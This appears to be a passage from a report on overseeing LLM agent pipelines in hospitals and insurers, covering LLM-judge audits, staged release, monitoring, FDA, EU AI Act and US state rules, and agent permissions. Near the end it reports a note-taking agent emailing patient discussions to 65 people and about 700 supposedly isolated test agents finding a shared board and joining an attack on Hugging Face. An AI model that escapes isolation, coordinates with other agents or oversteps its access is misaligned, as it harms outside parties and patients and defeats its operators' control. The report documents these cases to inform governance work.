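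Using a language model as the auditor usually saves less human work than it seems to. People first have to measure s, the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and a, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the judge accepts a share q of all answers, then:

true accuracy = (q − a) / (s − a)

When q is 0.92 and a is 0.60, the true accuracy is 91% if s is 0.95 but 86% if s is 0.97. People therefore have to label many answers to measure s and a precisely. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to text questions. Even under ideal assumptions, only 6 of the 56 pairings needed fewer human labels than a simple random audit. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about GPT-5.5's answers 84% of the time, yet using it would have taken four times as many labels as the random audit.

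### Releasing a pipeline in stages

Audits of auto-accepted records begin after release, when errors can already affect patients. In a silent run before release, the pipeline processes live records while staff work as usual, and only the evaluation team sees its output. Staff therefore make their decisions blind to the pipeline's, and the team can compare the two with little extra work. A silent run can't reveal automation bias, because nobody is using the output yet.

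SCM Navigator's results suggest why a silent run is useful. On 232 past cases, the better models had specificities of 0.95 to 0.99, compared with 0.74 in live use. Part of the drop reflects which cases hospitalists responded to. But 30 of the 203 apparent false alarms were for patients who needed a level of care that hospitalists don't cover, often intensive care, and 22 were for patients under surgical services outside the programme. The criteria had no rules for these exclusions, which a silent run could have revealed before the tool sent hospitalists unsuitable cases.

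A cautious release might go through these stages:

1. Test the pipeline on past records that took no part in its development.
2. Run it silently on live records.
3. Show staff the output, and have them approve every result.
4. Auto-accept one low-risk label, such as routine scheduling, and audit a random sample.
5. Add other labels one at a time, each with its own audit.

Amoei and Poenaru advise setting the thresholds for such decisions before the audit begins. If the confidence interval includes the threshold, they recommend checking more cases or restricting the system's use. Suppose a hospital tolerates a 1% error rate and finds one error in 300 checks. The measured rate is 0.3%, but the upper confidence limit is 1.6%, so the pipeline isn't ready for the next stage.

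A new model can undo this work even if nothing else changes. With the same prompt, the four models that Lu and colleagues compared had sensitivities from 0.23 to 0.82. In the Stanford workflow, GPT-4o found 94% of suitable patients in past cases, the newer GPT-4.1 found 86%, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini found 23%. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could be chance, but a hospital can't assume a newer model will do at least as well. It should therefore record the exact model version and repeat the tests whenever the model, prompt, document search or parser changes.

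Repeating a run once may not be enough, because a single run could make an unchanged pipeline look better or worse than before. When Masimov and colleagues ran their pipeline three times, only about 12% of the errors it caught at least once were caught in all three runs.

### Monitoring, logs and returning to full review

The records can change even when the pipeline doesn't. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), which describes a pipeline for insurance claims, recommends regular expert audits and tracking how often the agent fills in each field. If a hospital changes its discharge template and the share of records listing a blood thinner falls from 12% to 4%, the agent has probably stopped finding the drug. The paper also suggests counting documents that fit no known template, and writing a template for any new format that exceeds 5% of the volume.

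These counts need no human labels, so ordinary code can check them every day. The agent in the invented inbox flags about 140 of 1,000 messages a day. If the count varied only by chance, it would nearly always fall between 107 and 173. Real inboxes also vary by weekday and season, so the limits would have to allow for that. Even when the count is normal, the agent could be flagging the wrong messages.

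When an audit finds an error, staff need to know where it came from and which other records it affected. If the father's embolism was recorded as the knee patient's own, a useful log would link the entry to the sentence in the discharge note and name the agent, model version and prompt that produced it. Staff could then find every family history extracted by the same version. *From Guardrails to Compilers*, by Zheng, Chua and colleagues, presents a design rather than a working system. The design would keep these links even when an agent condenses several records into one statement. It would also require a signature and a reason for every human override, so that nobody could later pass off a failure as a clinical judgement.

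Such logs help investigators more than they help reviewers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who read a long record of an agent's steps missed small but important errors. A clearer display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

A hospital should also decide in advance what will send a pipeline back to full review. Suppose it checks 300 auto-accepted records a month and returns to full review if five or more are wrong. This table shows the chance that a single audit would trigger the rule.

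| True error rate | Chance that one audit triggers full review |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 2% | 72% |
| 3% | 95% |

The rule quickly detects a large increase in errors but could take months to detect a rate of 1%. Even if the rate stayed at 0.5%, the rule would cause a false alarm in about one year in five. The rule also counts all errors equally, so the hospital needs another rule for serious ones. For example, a single missed blood clot could stop auto-acceptance for that kind of message until someone finds the cause.

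Reverting to an earlier version is quick if the hospital has kept the old model, prompts and code together, but it won't help if a new note template caused the problem. The hospital must also correct the records that the faulty version wrote and any that other agents derived from them.

Full review requires staff the hospital may no longer have. At one minute per message, reading 1,000 messages a day takes about 17 hours of nursing time. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* discusses other responses, including adding a second way of checking, delaying decisions and suspending the service. A research team can stop sorting archived notes for a month with little harm, but a hospital can't leave an inbox unread when it may contain a message about a swollen calf. A hospital that automates triage therefore needs nurses who are available the same day.

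## What regulators and health organisations require

US regulators have no rules specifically for AI agents in healthcare, and industry groups have been issuing guidance in the meantime (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*). Older rules still cover parts of a pipeline, and which ones apply depends on whether the pipeline advises a clinician, triages patients, denies payment or changes a trial record.

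### When software counts as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from January, explains how the agency reads the exemption. The guidance is not binding, but the four conditions it interprets are law:

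1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or discharge summaries.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

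The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by explaining the software's inputs, method and test results in plain language, and by having the output show which patient data are missing. In the agency's view, software for urgent decisions fails this condition because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning.

Two of the guidance's examples concern digoxin, the drug in PharmMesh's hardest test case. Software that estimates the risk of digoxin poisoning from symptoms and blood levels, and indicates an antidote for high-risk patients, is a device, while software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin is not. PharmMesh drafts a care plan and shows a red light for a poisoned patient, so a commercial version would be close to the poisoning-risk example.

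The FDA's closest examples to message triage are about back pain. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules on software that assigns patients with chronic back pain to one care pathway, if a professional reviews the recommendation. But it intends to regulate the same function for acute back pain after an injury, where the patient may need immediate treatment.

An unattended agent that labels the knee patient's swollen calf as routine would probably be a medical device, because no professional receives a recommendation to review and a possible clot is urgent. The FDA does not typically regulate administrative tasks such as scheduling, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), so moving her physiotherapy appointment would typically be unregulated. A message about her calf and her appointment can therefore need a regulated function and an unregulated one.

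It is harder to tell whether agents that change records are regulated. The Bipartisan Policy Center says a tool that only transcribes clinical notes would probably fall outside FDA oversight unless it also suggested diagnoses or treatments. By the same reasoning, an agent that copies drugs from a discharge note into the chart would usually fall outside it too. But if that agent leaves out apixaban, a regulated triage tool will later work from an incomplete chart. A warning about missing data would not help, because the chart would look the same if the patient had never taken the drug.

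The FDA may change its approach. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. The paper has no legal force, and formal policy could be months or years away, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's paper grades software by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Whether an agent counts as a device would depend on what it does.

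The FDA also asked whether agents need extra oversight when they act in several steps, use outside tools or leave fewer chances for human review, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). In November, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the agency had received hundreds of comments. The FDA hopes to draft guidance on generative AI within the next year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

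### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. A clinical system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions falls into this group. A system is also high-risk if its use is one the Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage, public authorities' decisions about eligibility for healthcare, or risk assessment and pricing in health insurance.

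The maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The maker must also help them stay aware of automation bias. A hospital that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

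These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in regulated products, but the EU postponed both dates in amendments that were in force by 29 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Medical-device law applies in the meantime.

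The stand-alone list includes agents that rank patients arriving at an emergency department. An agent that judges the urgency of the knee patient's portal message is not obviously an emergency triage system, but it could be high-risk as a medical device. An agent that labels archived notes for a research registry may not be high-risk by either route, although its errors could affect thousands of records.

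### Who may refuse to pay for care

US states have gone further than federal regulators in requiring a person to make certain decisions. Seven states passed laws in 2026 on insurers' use of AI, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026):

| State | Takes effect | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | 11 June 2026 | Only a licensed physician or health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary |
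| Iowa | 1 July 2026 | AI may do the first review, but a qualified person makes the final decision to refuse |
| Alabama | 1 October 2026 | Insurers disclose their use of AI and certify each year that they monitor its accuracy |
| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | A qualified professional reviews a medical-necessity refusal before it goes out |
| Georgia | 1 January 2027 | A licensed provider reviews and approves refusals |
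| Utah | 1 January 2027 | Refusals rest on a reviewer's independent medical judgement |
| Illinois | 1 January 2028 | A person reviews each decision to replace a billed code with a cheaper one |

California, Texas, Arizona, Nebraska, Connecticut and Maryland already had laws on the subject. Maryland's insurers must report every quarter whether they used AI in adverse decisions, according to the American Medical Association. State laws generally do not cover Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the federal programme for older people. Since 2024, federal rules have required clinicians to review those plans' refusals.

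Colorado's law has the widest reach. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), which the governor approved on 2 June, requires a licensed professional with relevant expertise to review and approve any refusal that relies on medical necessity. Insurers must also keep audit logs and periodically review the system's performance. The act is due to take effect in January, barring a referendum petition.

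Suppose the knee patient's physiotherapist asks a Colorado insurer to pay for 12 more sessions. One agent extracts facts from her chart, another compares them with the insurer's criteria, and a third recommends a decision. The insurer may follow a recommendation to pay without involving a clinician, but a clinician must agree before the insurer refuses the request.

This rule protects patients from unreviewed refusals but leaves insurers exposed to unreviewed approvals, the main error in Seck's baseline systems. It may also fail to stop a wrong refusal. If the first agent loses the date of the patient's operation and the clinician reads only the agents' summary, the refusal may look justified. The act requires the AI system to use the patient's own history but does not require the clinician to open the original chart.

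An Iowa law bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for delaying or downgrading a request, according to the National Law Review. A pipeline that escalates doubtful requests to a slow human queue might cause such a delay.

### Changes to clinical-trial records

Rules for trial data focus on who changed a record and whether others can reconstruct the change. Part 11 of the FDA's regulations, in force since 1997, requires secure, time-stamped audit trails for electronic records, and a change must not hide the earlier value. Each electronic signature must belong to one person, so an agent should not sign off data under a nurse's name.

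Under ICH E6(R3), the international guideline on good clinical practice, a correction must be traceable to the person or computer system that made it, and source records must support it. Regulators and drug companies agreed on the guideline in January 2025, the EU began applying it that July, and the FDA published it as non-binding guidance in September.

Following these rules would expose some failures of a pipeline that fills in trial forms. If a repair agent changes a participant's weight from 38 kg to 83 kg, the audit trail must keep the original value and show which system replaced it. The agent would also need a source for the change, such as a nurse's original entry, not just a guess that someone swapped the digits.

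An audit trail can be complete even when a value is wrong. If an agent misreads the date of a follow-up visit, the trail can still show exactly when it entered the wrong date. A value that the agent never extracted may leave no entry at all, so an inspector would have to compare the form with the chart to notice the omission.

### How much review counts

None of these rules sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. A Colorado clinician who approved 60 refusals an hour might comply, though the insurer would have to tell the state how its human oversight works and what qualifications its reviewers have, which gives officials a chance to object. The FDA's fourth condition requires that a clinician be able to check the software's reasoning, but not that anyone actually check it. The AI Act calls for "effective" oversight but gives no number, so a hospital would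 have to set its own standard and could test reviewers against it by planting known errors.

The rules also differ on whether people can check a sample instead of approving every item. Colorado's act rules out sampling for medical-necessity refusals. For approvals it requires only periodic review, which a random audit could provide. The AI Act requires oversight to match a system's risk and autonomy, but requires people to verify every result only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. A hospital could therefore argue that it may audit a sample of triage labels, provided that staff can still intervene.

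In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which could include clinicians reviewing a sample of real outputs. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that such monitoring may require new legal powers and that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade-off in practice.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory advice, has long campaigned for more use of AI judges. Under the paper's approach, a model that grades a device's test answers would have to be independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the underlying model. This is stricter than the practice in many of the pipelines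 described above, which use one model for every role.

### When two vendors' agents produce one error

Suppose one company's agent leaves apixaban, a blood thinner, out of the knee patient's chart. A week later she writes that she has had a nosebleed for an hour. Another company's agent finds no blood thinner in the chart and labels her message routine. That company can show that its agent reasoned correctly from the chart. The company whose agent left out the drug can reply that it sells a text-extraction tool and that the hospital should have checked the result.

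Current rules only partly settle who is responsible. The FDA's paper makes a device's manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product, including any model it buys from another company. But the other vendor's chart entry is an input to the triage device rather than part of it. The AI Act requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, but this requirement does not clearly cover two separate products that a hospital connects. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

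Colorado's act is clearer about insurers. Its duties apply whether an insurer runs its own AI or works through another company's, but the act does not divide the blame between the insurer and the other company.

*Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association published a framework in late October 2026 on who should be responsible for clinical AI's decisions, actions and failures. The framework expresses the association's views and is not law. *Agentic AI in Healthcare* (Roberts and Kowalczyk, 2026) argues that organisations must govern every step an agent takes as well as its answer. In the nosebleed case, someone who tested only the triage agent would find nothing wrong. A shared log could show where apixaban disappeared, but the hospital's contracts would have to specify who pays for the harm and who must correct the other affected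 charts.

### Finding the agents and limiting what they can do

Hospitals need to know which agents they use in order to oversee them, but *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of US health systems had an AI steering committee and only 10% had an automated inventory of the AI tools in clinical use. Many committees also work under rules written for software that gives advice, and *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* points out that these rules were not designed for agents that send messages or update medication lists without approval of each step.

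Staff deploy some agents without committee review. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reported in October that 72% of 250 health security and AI officials knew of AI tools or agents that staff had deployed without formal approval from the IT department. The survey was for Imprivata, which sells digital security. One unapproved tool in an organisation would be enough for a yes, so the 72% is not the share of agents that are unauthorised. In the same survey, 28% of organisations had agents in live use, compared with 3% in Microsoft's January survey, though the two surveys may have defined agents differently.

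An unauthorised agent can do harm without making a clinical mistake. In 2024, a note-taking agent joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. Testing the summary for accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

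US privacy rules already require hospitals to control and log access to electronic health records, including access by software. Tsipursky (2026), in *Why Hospitals Need Authority Maps for AI Agents*, argues that hospitals also need to list what each agent may do with that access, and name a person who answers for it. This invented example applies the idea to the knee patient's pipeline:

| Agent | May read | May do alone | Needs a person's approval |
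|---|---|---|---|
| Message classifier | New messages, drug list, recent operations | Add an urgency label | Close a message |
| Extraction agent | Discharge notes | Save proposed entries separately from the chart | Change drugs, allergies or diagnoses |
| Scheduling agent | Appointment calendar | Move a routine visit | Cancel a follow-up after surgery |
| Reply agent | The message and its label | Write a draft | Send medical advice |

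Ordinary code should enforce these limits, because an agent can ignore an instruction in its prompt. Each agent also needs its own account. If the extraction agent used a nurse's login, it would have all the nurse's permissions, and the log would record its mistakes as the nurse's. Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, told Bettelheim that hospitals should consider credentials that let an agent do one task for a limited time. These would also stop a forgotten pilot project from running for months after its owner has left.

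Agents still need monitoring after they are approved. A leader at Rush, a health system in Chicago, told the AMA that operations managers must learn to manage agents rather than wait for the IT department to monitor everything. A nurse manager, for example, is more likely than a security engineer to notice that urgent messages have stopped arriving from one clinic.

Limits on individual agents may not be enough when the agents can communicate. Tsipursky cites a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security test found a shared message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A hospital's agents could combine their permissions even without hostile intent. If one agent can read psychiatric notes and another can message patients' relatives, a shared workspace could let the second send relatives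 what the first has read. The hospital would therefore have to control what the agents share as well as what each can open.
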